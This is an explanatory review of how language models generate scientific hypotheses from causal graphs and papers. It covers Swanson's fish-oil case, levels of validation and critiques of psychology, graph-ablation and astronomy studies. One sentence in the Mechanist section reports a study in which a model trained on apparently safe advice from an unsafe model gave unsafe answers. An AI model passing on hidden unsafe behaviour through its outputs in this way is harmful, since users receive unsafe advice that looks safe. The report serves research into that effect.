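# Scientific hypotheses generated by language models from causal graphs and domain data: what has been rated, recovered and tested

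## What counts as a new and validated hypothesis

Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can generate hypotheses, or claims that scientists could test. A researcher gives the model a field's papers, a dataset, or a graph of cause-and-effect claims taken from the literature, and the model returns new claims in ordinary sentences. Researchers have built such systems for psychology, astronomy, biomedicine and several other fields, and the number of papers about them has risen steeply since 2023.

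Testing has lagged behind hypothesis generation. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* (Hasib, Jo and colleagues, 2025) covered 83 papers published between 2018 and July 2025. Fifty generated ideas or hypotheses, and 16 went on to test them. The biomedical review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed findings from several systems, but describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal". In this literature, "validated" can mean anything from a panel of experts approving of a claim to patients improving in a trial.

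### Hypotheses, ideas, predictions and explanations

A hypothesis is a specific claim that an observation or experiment could count against. An invented example, used in the rest of this section, is that joining a choir makes poor sleepers wake less often at night because fixed rehearsal times make their bedtimes more regular.

"Study how hobbies affect sleep" is only a research idea, because it names a topic and no observation could contradict it. A prediction states what a particular study should find if the hypothesis holds, for example that poor sleepers assigned to a choir will record fewer wakings after eight weeks than those left on a waiting list. An explanation gives the reason for an effect, for example that the singers sleep better because they keep regular bedtimes. The prediction can come true even if the explanation is wrong, since the singers might sleep better because they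 made friends. Published work often blurs these terms. Hasib and colleagues treat "hypothesis/idea generation" as a single step, so their set of 50 papers includes systems that produce only research ideas.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The oldest method of finding hypotheses in text predates language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed without running an experiment that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. A few papers on Raynaud's had reported that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, Swanson then searched the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. No paper had connected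 the two findings, and Swanson called such material "undiscovered public knowledge".

The reasoning is that if A affects B and B affects C, then A may affect C. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, distinguishes two ways of using it. In an open search, the researcher starts with one thing, such as a disease, and looks for something not yet known to be linked to it. In a closed search, the researcher already suspects that two things are linked and looks for the steps between them.

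Chains of this kind are extremely common, so the hard part is choosing among them. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, processed 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, the main database of biomedical papers, and found 10.9 million associations among 112,805 genes, drugs, diseases and other terms. He ranked everything that shared intermediate terms with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when he counted the shared terms, and 1,512th when he weighted them by how informative they were. Small and Garfield (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, pointed out that allowing longer chains makes the list even longer, although they thought the extra variety might be good.

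DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) tested fish oil in a clinical trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither patients nor assessors knew which. They then exposed the patients to cold and measured how long an attack took to begin. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying illness, benefited. Of the 11 such patients on fish oil who had an attack at the first visit, five did not have one when exposed to cold at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

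Swanson (1989), in a letter under the same title as Small and Garfield's, presented the trial as support for his method. The passage he quoted came from an earlier report of 1988 and referred to Raynaud's patients in general, not only those with the primary form. Wren called the trial "proof", which is too strong. His own search found only five papers on fish oil and Raynaud's: three about text mining, the trial itself, and one that reported no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with mixed cryoglobulinaemia, a syndrome in which Raynaud's is one of many symptoms. A later meta-analysis, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), covered 20 randomised trials of treatments for Raynaud's, three of them on essential fatty acids. It found no significant differences for any nutritional supplement and rated most of the 20 trials as poor in quality. This evidence is too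 thin to show that fish oil does nothing, but it does mean that the method's best-known success rests largely on one small trial, in which only some of the patients improved.

### What language models and graphs add

Swanson's early software matched words in the titles of articles. A language model can process whole passages and identify which thing affects which, and in what direction. It can also write the resulting hypothesis as a sentence, with a mechanism and a proposed test. Hasib and colleagues found systems that use language models to split a research question into smaller ones, choose papers, and draft and rank candidate hypotheses. The model also draws on its training data, which makes its output harder to interpret. A hypothesis that seems to follow from the papers supplied may be an imperfect reproduction of a finding from some other paper. This is called leakage, meaning that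 the answer, or much of it, was already available to the model in its training data or sources.

A causal graph is a network whose nodes are concepts and whose arrows represent claims that one concept causes another. Swanson's argument forms a very small one, with arrows from fish oil to blood viscosity and from viscosity to Raynaud's. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, recovered his hypothesis semi-automatically from assertions that software had extracted from papers. Tong and colleagues later built a causal graph from 43,312 psychology papers. Arrows can also be weighted. Influence Search, a tool that Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues describe in an essay for the OECD, weights each link by how often and how firmly it is stated in papers. A knowledge graph is a broader network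 of facts that links entities such as genes, drugs and diseases by many kinds of relation, not only causal ones. Programs often search such graphs by link prediction, scoring pairs of unconnected nodes by how likely a link between them is.

An arrow in a graph of published claims records that somebody asserted an effect. A structural causal model is a set of equations saying how each variable depends on its causes, and researchers can fit it to data. For the choir, let C be 1 for people who join and 0 for people who do not, let R be the regularity of their bedtimes, and let W be the number of times they wake at night:

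R = aC + u

W = bR + cC + v

Here u and v stand for all other influences, and c is any effect of the choir that does not pass through bedtimes. The total effect of joining is ab + c. Suppose a is 2, b is −0.5 and c is 1, perhaps because evening singing leaves people too excited to sleep soundly. The total effect on waking is then zero, even though choirs make bedtimes regular and regular bedtimes reduce waking. A graph that holds only the two published claims does not show this. Fitted equations can also mislead, because the result depends on which causes the researcher included. If healthy people are both more likely to join choirs and better sleepers, a model that leaves out health will attribute the effect of health to the choir.

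### New, and true

Rated novelty is experts' judgment of how new a hypothesis is. Literature novelty is the absence of the hypothesis from earlier publications, as far as a search can establish. Experts can easily rate a published hypothesis as new, since they may never have seen the paper if it comes from a neighbouring field.

Whether a hypothesis is new to the literature also depends on how wide the search is. Kostoff (2008), in *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?*, observed that papers of the late 1970s had already discussed fish oil in connection with thrombosis and vascular disease. Hospitals commonly list Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease, so whether Swanson's hypothesis was new depends on whether "the Raynaud's literature" includes that larger field. One text-mining program, using data from November 2003, proposed curcumin, an ingredient of turmeric, as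 a treatment for multiple sclerosis, Crohn's disease and disorders of the retina, but Kostoff found earlier papers or patents for all three. The program had searched the subject labels that indexers assign to articles, and he argued that a check has to cover the text as well. His own procedure also covers citations and patents, and then consults experts in the fields on both sides of the proposed link.

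*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the "verification gap", the difference between what research agents produce and what anyone can check. Of the 24 systems it coded, only nine reported any method of checking novelty. That count is approximate, because a second coder agreed with the first on novelty in only 60% of a sample. Most of the systems do computing research rather than natural science.

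Even a careful novelty check doesn't show whether a hypothesis is true. Ding and colleagues point out that a hypothesis can be absent from the literature, fit every link in a knowledge graph and still be biologically false, because the graph is incomplete and curated by people. Two topics may also be unconnected in the literature because they are unrelated. Kostoff's example is a proposal to treat Huntington's disease with insulin, which a program generated after finding similarities between Huntington's and diabetes. A specialist told him that Huntington's involves a problem with releasing insulin, not a shortage of it, and that there was no reason to expect the treatment to work. Smalheiser and colleagues say that, other things being equal, the further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more surprising it is and the less likely it is to be true.

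### Five levels of support

The checks researchers apply to generated hypotheses fall into five levels. Hypotheses need not pass through these levels in order, and some go straight to an experiment.

At the lowest level of validation, experts rate the hypothesis. For example, ten sleep researchers read the choir claim and score it for novelty and plausibility. They can reject claims that are incoherent, already familiar to them, or in conflict with facts they know. Mixing in a comparison set, such as unlabeled hypotheses written by people, shows whether the raters prefer the model's hypotheses. Rating doesn't involve observing any singers, so a false claim can score as well as a true one.

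A recovered hypothesis matches a finding withheld from the model, for example because it was published later. Suppose a model trained on text up to 2025 proposes the choir effect, and a paper reporting it appears in 2026. Bekhuis suggested tests of this kind in 2006, using literature cut off at a chosen date. If the system matches later findings more often than random guesses do, luck is a poor explanation for its record. The test fails if there is leakage, which a cutoff date does not rule out. A program called LitLinker used papers from before 2004 to predict connections that appeared in 2004 and 2005, but Kostoff found that all three of its published examples had appeared in earlier papers or patents. Ding and colleagues also stress that recovery works only where somebody has already found the answer. How much to believe a recovered claim depends on the study it matches.

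The third level is support from data that were not used to generate the hypothesis. For example, an existing survey of 5,000 adults might have recorded both choir membership and sleep. If choir members wake just as often as everyone else, that is evidence against the hypothesis. If they wake less often, a statistical test can show that chance is an unlikely explanation, provided the researchers report every test they ran. Someone who tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass if the tests are independent. Ding and colleagues found that typical automated pipelines keep no record of the comparisons they discard. A survey also cannot by itself rule out that good health explains both the singing and the better sleep.

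A hypothesis has been experimentally tested if researchers have run a new, controlled experiment that could have contradicted it. For example, they might randomly assign 600 poor sleepers to a choir with fixed rehearsal times, a choir whose times keep changing, or a waiting list. Random assignment makes the groups equally healthy, apart from chance differences. Comparing the fixed-time choir with the waiting list tests whether joining improves sleep, and comparing the two choirs tests whether regular rehearsals are the reason. The result applies only to what the experiment studied. Many laboratory tests in biomedicine are done in vitro, on cells or molecules outside a living body, and their results, like those from animals, may not hold in people. Wren and colleagues inferred from the literature that the antipsychotic chlorpromazine might reduce enlargement of the heart, and it did so in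 mice. But two specialists told Kostoff that there was not enough evidence to pursue it in people, in whom the drug has known cardiac side effects.

The highest level is replication by another team. A second team repeats the choir trial in another town, with different singers and staff. If the effect appears again, it is much less likely that the first result came from chance, an undetected fault in the first team's methods, or something peculiar to its choir, such as the conductor. Fish oil for primary Raynaud's has reached the fourth level, with one favourable experiment and no clear replication.

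## Psychology: hypotheses from a causal graph of 43,312 papers

Tong, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Automating psychological hypothesis generation with AI*, used the language model GPT-4 to turn 43,312 psychology papers into a causal graph. They searched the graph for missing links and had GPT-4 write 130 hypotheses about well-being. The reasoning resembles Swanson's, on a much larger scale, in assuming that two concepts linked to the same things may also be linked to each other. Reviewers rated 120 of the hypotheses for novelty and usefulness. The team did not test any of the hypotheses on people, and no later study appears to have done so.

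### Choosing the papers

The papers came from the PMC Open Access Subset, a free collection of more than two million full-text articles in science and medicine. The team used subject information and keywords such as "psychol" to narrow these to about 140,000. To limit the cost, they kept only articles from journals with "Psychol" in the title.

In an appendix, Tong and colleagues estimate that processing these articles with GPT-4 would cost about $40,000, for 40 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model takes in). But they also assume about 5,500 words per article, which comes to 220 million words for 40,000 articles. Either the estimate is wrong or GPT-4 processed only a fraction of each article.

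The open-access journal *Frontiers in Psychology* published 35,797 of the 43,312 papers (83%), and the next largest source, *BMC Psychology*, published 1,154. About 63% of the papers appeared between 2019 and 2023. The graph therefore represents recent work in one journal far better than it represents psychology as a whole.

This matters because the system treats a missing link as a sign of novelty, and an effect that psychologists have known for decades from subscription journals could easily be missing. GPT-4 also had instructions to leave out any relationship that a paper attributed to other research, which made such gaps more likely. A classic effect that hundreds of the papers cite in their introductions would enter the graph only if one of them reported it as its own finding.

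### Extracting causes and effects

Software removed the reference lists and cut each article into pieces of at most 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 then listed the main causal and correlational relationships in each piece. Each entry contained a pair of concepts with the cause first, a label of "causality" or "correlation", and, for causal relationships, whether the effect was positive or negative. In one example, cognitive reappraisal (rethinking a situation to feel differently about it) has a positive causal effect on psychological well-being. GPT-4 then checked the pairs for relevance, causality and direction, and experts periodically looked at random samples.

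The team also had four graduate students check 289 relationships that GPT-4 had extracted from 21 articles the students knew well. The students judged whether each relationship was in the article and, if so, whether the article presented it as causal or correlational.

| GPT-4's label | Students: causal | Students: correlational | Students: not in the article | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 156 | 51 | 31 | 238 |
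| Correlational | 32 | 14 | 5 | 51 |
| Total | 188 | 65 | 36 | 289 |

The students found 253 of the 289 relationships (87.54%) in the articles, and Tong and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 can extract relationships accurately. But the arrows in a causal graph represent causal relationships, and the students agreed with only 156 of the 238 causal labels (65.55%). If errors are independent, there is about a 43% chance that both arrows in a two-arrow chain are correct.

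GPT-4's labels barely predicted the students' judgments. The students judged the relationship to be causal in 66% of the cases GPT-4 had labelled causal and 63% of those it had labelled correlational. The comparison is rough because the second group had only 51 relationships, but it gives no reason to trust GPT-4's distinction between the two. The students also checked only relationships that GPT-4 had extracted, so the check doesn't show how many it missed.

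Even perfect extraction would only reproduce what the papers claim. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) applied a trained classifier to the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts from observational studies and found a causal claim in 31.0% of them. Such studies have the same weakness as the choir survey. An extraction program that follows a paper's wording will turn an overstated correlation into a causal link in the graph.

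In the later *EmpiriGraph-Psy*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had psychology students annotate 210 abstracts from six journals. Their scheme separates associations from directional effects and marks each relationship as supported by the study's results, tested but not supported, or only hypothesised. The entries in Tong and colleagues' graph have no field for this last distinction, so an effect that was only hypothesised could look the same as one the results supported.

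Zhao and colleagues then tested how well language models could reproduce the annotations. Their best system, which split the work into five steps between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, had an average F1 score of 0.74. F1 combines the share of extracted relationships that are correct with the share of correct relationships that the system extracted, and a perfect score is 1. The result was only slightly below the agreement between human annotators, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the abstracts. The scoring matched graphs by their shape, and 13 of the 100 matched concept pairs the team inspected were not the same concept, so 0.74 may be slightly too high. The team's category of directional effects also includes statements that one variable "predicts" another, which need not be causal.

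Repeating the extraction is another safeguard. *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025) describes a similar graph for economics working papers. GPT-4o-mini summarised each paper three times and extracted links from each summary three times. Comparing the nine lists shows which links appear consistently and which appear in only one.

### The resulting graph

The finished psychology graph contains about 197,000 concepts and 235,000 links. Depression has the most incoming links (2,002), followed by anxiety (1,606). Well-being has 874. Microglial activation, a response of immune cells in the brain, has 734, more than job satisfaction or stress.

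The graph is very sparse. A concept has about 2.4 links on average, counting both incoming and outgoing links, though a few popular concepts have hundreds. The graph is sparse partly because different wordings of the same idea often become separate concepts. "Depression" and "depressive symptoms" are both among the 20 concepts with the most incoming links, as are "well-being", "life satisfaction" and "mental health", which overlap heavily. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts in the graph have similar meanings.

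Duplicate concepts in the graph can make an old idea look new. If several papers report that gratitude increases life satisfaction, the graph may still have no link between gratitude and well-being. A program searching for missing links could then propose that gratitude increases well-being, although many psychologists treat life satisfaction as part of well-being.

### Predicting missing links

The search began with node2vec, which represents each concept as a vector (a list of numbers). It takes many random walks along the graph's links and gives similar vectors to concepts that often appear near each other on the walks. The system compared the vectors of concepts that had no direct link, then scored the pairs by how much their neighbours overlapped and kept the highest-scoring ones.

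The score was the Jaccard similarity. If N(x) is the set of concepts with a link to x, and N(y) the set with a link to y, then

J(x, y) = |N(x) ∩ N(y)| / |N(x) ∪ N(y)|

The score is the number of neighbours that x and y share, divided by the total number of distinct neighbours they have between them. It runs from 0, when they share none, to 1, when they have exactly the same neighbours.

Tong and colleagues illustrate the method with the behavioural inhibition system, a proposed brain system that makes people hold back when they sense a threat. In the graph, it is linked to the behavioural activation system, which drives people towards rewards, and to that system's response to reward. The concept "interference" is linked to the same two concepts. These shared neighbours suggest that behavioural inhibition and interference may also be linked.

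Suppose, with invented numbers, that behavioural inhibition has six neighbours, interference has four, and they share two. Together they have 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 different neighbours, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. If interference had 40 neighbours and shared only two, the total would be 44 and the score would fall to about 0.05.

The paper calls the ranked scores probabilities, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean a 25% chance that the link is real. To turn scores into probabilities, the team would have had to remove known links from the graph, or wait for new findings, and count how often pairs with each score proved to be linked.

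The score also doesn't show which of two concepts causes the other, because swapping x and y leaves the formula unchanged. Behavioural inhibition and interference, for example, score 0.25 in either order.

The formula also ignores the direction of the arrows between the two concepts and their shared neighbours. One of these neighbours is behavioural activation. If inhibition affects activation and activation affects interference, the arrows form a chain like Swanson's, and an effect of inhibition on interference is a reasonable guess. If activation affects both of the others, they may rise and fall together without either affecting the other. If both of them affect activation, they may be unrelated. All three arrangements add the same amount to the score. Positive and negative effects also count the same, although two concepts with opposite effects on a third would suggest a different hypothesis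 from two with the same effect.

Using well-being as one end of every pair also biases the ranking towards concepts that already have many links. If well-being's 874 incoming links come from different concepts, it has at least 874 neighbours. A concept with ten neighbours can then score at most 10/874, or about 0.01, even if well-being shares all ten. If well-being has exactly 874 neighbours, a concept with 400 scores above 0.08 when only 100 of them are shared. Concepts with many links are often the ones that psychologists have studied most, so favouring them seems odd in a search for new ideas.

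### From pairs of concepts to sentences

GPT-4 turned the chosen pairs into hypotheses. The Jaccard score has no direction, so GPT-4 had to choose which concept was the cause, and it also supplied the mechanism. For the pair "divergent thinking exercises" and "well-being", it proposed that creative exercises broaden people's sense of self and purpose, which improves their well-being. This hypothesis is specific enough to test, but the graph contributed at most the suggestion that the two concepts are related.

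In one of the paper's examples, the hypothesis for the pair "microbiome diversity" and "well-being" never mentions the microbiome. The hypothesis, titled "Pandemic flourishing", says that some people may thrive during pandemics despite widespread stress. It would be hard to contradict, because a handful of thriving people would be enough to make it true.

This example means we can't assume that a novel hypothesis came from the graph, since the idea may have come from GPT-4's training data. One example doesn't show how often GPT-4 left the pairs unused, but a simple check would be to count how many of the 130 hypotheses mention both concepts in their pair and claim a relationship between them.

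### The rating study

Tong and colleagues compared four groups of 30 hypotheses about well-being. They drew the first group at random from the 130 that the graph system had produced. For the second, two experienced psychologists picked the 30 most promising of the remaining 100.

The third group of hypotheses came from 13 doctoral students in positive psychology at Tsinghua University. They submitted 41 after four working days, and the team picked 30 at random. For the fourth group, the language model Claude-2 generated 50 hypotheses without the graph, and GPT-4 selected 30 as the best.

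Three psychology professors scored all 120 hypotheses from 1 to 10 for novelty and usefulness, in random order and without knowing where each came from. Usefulness meant practical relevance, for example to researchers or the public. Nobody rated how likely the hypotheses were to be true.

The professors agreed only weakly. The rank correlation between two raters is 1 if they put the hypotheses in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For novelty, the three pairs of professors had correlations of 0.387, 0.172 and 0.069. The reliability of their average score, estimated with the standard Spearman–Brown formula, is roughly 0.44, where 1 means no disagreement. The professors had different specialities, and a hypothesis that looked new to a social ecologist may have been familiar to a colleague who uses neuroscience methods.

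Two similar hypotheses received different novelty scores, which shows how uncertain an individual score can be. One, from the group that the psychologists picked, was that chatbots can improve socially isolated people's well-being by helping them feel connected. The other, from Claude-2, was that social robots can reduce loneliness in older people by providing a sense of support. On the paper's rescaled measure, the chatbot hypothesis scored 1.383 and the robot hypothesis 0.758.

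Claude-2's hypotheses had the lowest average novelty score, and the table shows how much higher the other groups scored. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Group compared with Claude-2 | Lead in mean novelty | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 0.71 | 1.12 | below 0.001 |
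| Graph system, random sample | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.007 |
| Graph system, psychologists' selection | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.085 |

The random sample from the graph system did clearly better than Claude-2. This is fairly strong evidence about these ratings, because GPT-4 had already discarded Claude-2's 20 weakest hypotheses. The psychologists' selection didn't clearly beat Claude-2 on mean novelty. The difference was smaller still with the median of the three professors' scores (p = 0.550), and statistically significant only with the highest (p = 0.014). The psychologists had also looked for practical relevance, which may be why their choices seemed no more novel than a random sample.

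Tong and colleagues say that the graph system "mirrored the expert-level insights" of the doctoral students, because neither of its groups of hypotheses differed significantly from the students'. But a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality. The students had the highest average, 0.17 above the random sample and 0.31 above the psychologists' selection. The published statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.16 to 0.49 for the first difference and −0.02 to 0.63 for the second. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with the students leading the selected hypotheses by nearly as much as they led Claude-2. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

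The abstract overstates the result. It states that the combined approach clearly surpassed hypotheses from a language model alone, and gives two statistics. But the second, t = 4.32, is from the comparison between the students and Claude-2, which did not involve the graph system.

The paper reports no clear difference in usefulness between the groups, but the statistics it gives, F(3,116) = 5.25 and p = 0.553, are inconsistent. An F of 5.25 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.002, which would be a clear difference, while a p-value of 0.553 needs an F of about 0.7. The paper's description of the result fits the p-value, so the F is probably the misprint.

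The paper also offers a computer analysis of meaning in support of the ratings. The team converted each hypothesis into a vector with BERT, an older language model, reduced the vectors to points on a two-dimensional map, and measured the distances between points in the same group. The students' hypotheses were the most spread out, significantly more so than the random sample from the graph system (p = 0.0036), which counts against the claim that the two were alike. Reducing vectors to two dimensions also distorts distances, and a widely spread set of hypotheses is not necessarily a good one. The paper reports that group membership explained 86.96% of the variation in distance, but its F statistic implies about 13%.

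### Comparison with GPT-4 alone

The graph system used GPT-4 to write its hypotheses, so any difference between them and Claude-2's could have come from the language models rather than the graph. Tong and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, between 60 hypotheses from GPT-4 alone and 60 from the graph system. They drew the graph system's 60 at random from the 70 that the first study had not used.

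The graph system's hypotheses scored much higher for novelty than those from GPT-4 alone (d of about 1.2). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen hypothesis from the graph system would score higher than one from GPT-4 about 80% of the time. The result is more impressive because the psychologists had already taken their 30 favourites out of the pool. The two sets again did not differ clearly in usefulness (d = 0.24, p = 0.19).

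This is the paper's best evidence that its procedure changes what GPT-4 writes, but it doesn't show that the causal links were responsible. Without the graph, GPT-4 received a general request for new hypotheses about well-being, and a model that answers such a request many times may well return to the same themes. The graph system started each hypothesis from a different pair of concepts. Pairing well-being with random concepts from the same papers might have raised novelty just as much.

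The prompts also differed. GPT-4 without the graph had to name an independent variable, a dependent variable and the direction of their relationship, while some of the graph system's hypotheses had catchy titles such as "Virtual resilience". The professors may have been responding partly to this difference in style.

To test whether creative exercises improve well-being, researchers would need a trial like the choir one, perhaps with a comparison group that does equally enjoyable puzzles. Tong and colleagues note that their system shifts the need for scarce experts from generating hypotheses to evaluating them.

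### What graphs add in other systems

Other researchers have removed or altered the graph in similar systems and measured ratings, variety, or how much of the graph appeared in the output. None compared how often hypotheses made with and without a graph survived an experiment.

*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) included the random pairs that the psychology study lacked. Its graph links 123,128 scientific concepts based on which ones appear together in the titles or abstracts of more than 58 million papers. The links don't indicate cause. GPT-4 used the graph to propose research projects for 110 research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society, who rated 4,451 ideas from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting").

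A program used the graph to predict which pairs of concepts would lead to highly cited work. Some ideas started from one of these pairs, others from a random pair, and others only from the titles of the researchers' papers. The prompt was otherwise the same. Average interest was 2.350 for the predicted pairs, 2.446 for the random pairs and 2.414 for titles alone, so choosing pairs with the graph didn't raise interest and may have lowered it slightly. This doesn't directly contradict Tong and colleagues, because the ratings were of interest, not novelty, and the program selected for citations, but it does show why a comparison with random pairs is necessary.

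A small neural network that used only features of the graph was somewhat better than chance at picking out the ideas that group leaders rated highly. Ideas based on concepts with many links tended to get lower ratings, which is a reason to worry about a score that favours such concepts.

A graph may also add little to what a language model has already learned from training. Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026), in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, gave three language models 100 problems in battery science, each with a small graph of 15 to 18 facts. They compared the real graph with no graph, irrelevant facts, and a version with the relationships shuffled. Even without a graph, the models reproduced a substantial part of the real graph's content from their training. The effect of supplying the graph depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned far more of the supplied concepts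 when they came from the real graph than when they were irrelevant, a difference of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.008 for Mistral-7B.

Half the graph often worked nearly as well as the whole, and randomly chosen subsets could also come close. One materials scientist rated five examples without knowing which had used a graph. The full graph raised the average score for a specific mechanism from 2.4 to 4.0 out of 5, but the score for scientific plausibility rose only from 3.8 to 4.0. Such a small test gives at most a hint that graphs make hypotheses more specific without making them much more plausible.

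Other removal experiments also give mixed results. In *Graph2Idea* (2026), a system that builds graphs from retrieved papers, removing the graph lowered a language model's score for the relative quality of the ideas only from 0.29 to 0.28. In *MotivGraph-SoIQ* (2025), novelty fell by 0.39 points when plain source text replaced the structured graph, and by 0.86 when the system skipped discussion and revision with a mentor. *Caesar* (2026), which describes a program that explores the web, reports a large drop in scores when flat search results replaced the graph, and attributes it to the graph leading the program to more varied material.

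Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, measured variety directly. Their system investigates how AI models work, and draws on a knowledge graph of about 13,000 studies in that field and a second graph of 43 million papers from many disciplines. For the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 generated up to 140 hypotheses on a topic with and without the scientific knowledge graph. The team converted each hypothesis into a vector h and found the average of the vectors, c. For n hypotheses, the diversity of the set is the average distance from that centre:

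D = (1/n) Σ ‖hᵢ − c‖

Without the graph, diversity was lower and levelled off sooner as the number of hypotheses grew. The same happened in two other topic areas. The graph evidently helped the model keep finding different ideas. But D does not measure quality, and adding a few absurd hypotheses on unrelated subjects would raise it.

Wang and colleagues also report that another language model, GPT-5.6-sol, rated their system's hypotheses higher for novelty, impact and testability than those of two rival systems. The comparison was between complete systems, which differ in more than the graph. Unlike Tong and colleagues, they also ran experiments. In one, they trained an AI model on apparently safe laboratory advice from an unsafe model, and another on advice from an ordinary model. The first gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for the second. This experiment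 was a controlled test of a hypothesis, but there was no matching set of hypotheses made without the graph, so it can't show whether the graph improves the odds of success.

The least informative scores are those a model gives its own hypotheses. *SciNets* (Dubey, 2026) describes a system that retrieves up to ten papers on a question, builds a graph of their concepts, and looks for chains of links that could explain something new. A language model then writes three hypotheses and, in the same answer, scores each from 0 to 1 for novelty, feasibility and testability. Across six questions, the average novelty scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.89. The model was told to write "novel, testable" hypotheses, so its scores largely amount to a claim that it followed instructions. Dubey says the scores are not scientific validation.

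The system also measures whether a chain of causes found in the graph remains in the written hypothesis, and the results give further reason for doubt. For three of the six questions, no valid chain remained. One of these questions was what information theory could reveal about Alzheimer's disease, and its hypotheses had the highest average feasibility score of the six, 0.91.

Dubey also compared ways of using the graph on 14 further questions, counting a failure whenever the system could not extract a grounded chain of at least two concepts. Taking the shortest path between concepts never failed, looking for longer and more varied paths failed 42.9% of the time, and a version with no graph failed every time. The study did not assess whether any of the hypotheses were correct, and a hypothesis written without a graph could fail this test and still be correct.

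## Astronomy: hypotheses from a thousand papers and from observations

Ciucă, Ting and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Adversarial Prompting and Large Language Models*, generated astronomical hypotheses without a graph. They gave GPT-4 a searchable library of up to 1,000 papers and had a second copy of GPT-4 criticise its proposals. Later systems start from observations, such as a galaxy's light or a meteorite's chemistry. Most of the evidence for all these systems is expert ratings or agreement with results astronomers already had, although astronomy's public archives should make stricter tests unusually easy to run.

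### A proposer and a critic

The papers were about the Milky Way and the evolution of galaxies. Ciucă and colleagues took them from NASA's Astrophysics Data System, the main database of astronomical literature. They searched for refereed articles from the previous ten years whose abstracts mentioned Gaia, a European satellite that maps the positions and motions of stars. The search returned more than 1,000, so they favoured the most recent.

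GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, and a single paper can be longer than that, so it worked from excerpts of the 1,000 papers. Software cut the papers into chunks of 1,000 tokens and turned each chunk into a vector, with similar vectors for chunks on similar subjects. It also turned each request to GPT-4 into a vector, retrieved the chunks with the closest vectors, removed irrelevant material from them, and passed only the remaining text to GPT-4.

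GPT-4 proposed an idea from these passages. A second instance, with access to the same library, listed the idea's weaknesses and suggested improvements. A third instance reworded the criticism and passed it to the first, which tried again. Two rounds of this gave three versions of a hypothesis and two critiques. Google's Co-Scientist later used a similar debate between agents for biomedicine.

The software based each search on the conversation up to that point, so a criticism could also bring in passages that earlier searches had missed. This may be why criticism worked better with a large library, since a library of ten papers soon runs out of new passages.

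### Scores from two experts

The team tried libraries of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 papers and collected 60 hypotheses and 40 critiques. Two experts in galactic astronomy scored the hypotheses for scientific accuracy, creativity and feasibility, and the quality score was the average of the three. A score of 3 out of 5 meant a typical hypothesis from a competent PhD student.

With criticism, the average rose from 2.5 with 10 papers to about 4 with 1,000. Without criticism, a larger library hardly helped.

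These averages rest on very few hypotheses. The totals are consistent with five runs at each of the four library sizes, which would leave five hypotheses for each combination of library size and number of critiques. Ciucă and colleagues call the rise significant but report no statistical test, and they don't say how well the two experts agreed. In the psychology rating study, three professors agreed only weakly on novelty. Ciucă and colleagues had no students write hypotheses for comparison, so the "PhD student" label on the scale isn't based on measured student performance.

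The paper doesn't name the two experts. They may well have been authors, because the team writes that it chose galactic astronomy "utilizing our domain expertise to assess the results". The paper also doesn't mention blinding. If the experts knew which hypotheses had gone through criticism, or which came from the largest library, their expectations could have affected the scores.

The design also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the criticism. The proposer never revised its ideas without criticism, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts and searches. Ciucă and colleagues say the critic's improvements were "primarily in technical detail rather than deep insights". Raters who value a concrete research plan would give higher marks for such detail, even if the central idea stayed the same.

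### Dark matter around star clusters

One of the highly rated hypotheses, which GPT-4 generated using the full library and two rounds of criticism, was that small halos of dark matter surround some globular clusters and played a significant part in their formation. Globular clusters are dense balls of old stars orbiting the Milky Way. To test the hypothesis, astronomers would combine Gaia's measurements with four large surveys of stellar spectra and study the motions of stars at the clusters' edges. They would use an existing statistical method to separate a cluster's own stars from others in the same part of the sky.

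The experts liked the proposal's broad grasp of the field, its concrete plan and its use of earlier work. But the central idea was not new, and the proposal cites a 1984 paper for it. At most, the combination of data and method was original, and a creativity score can't distinguish that from a new idea.

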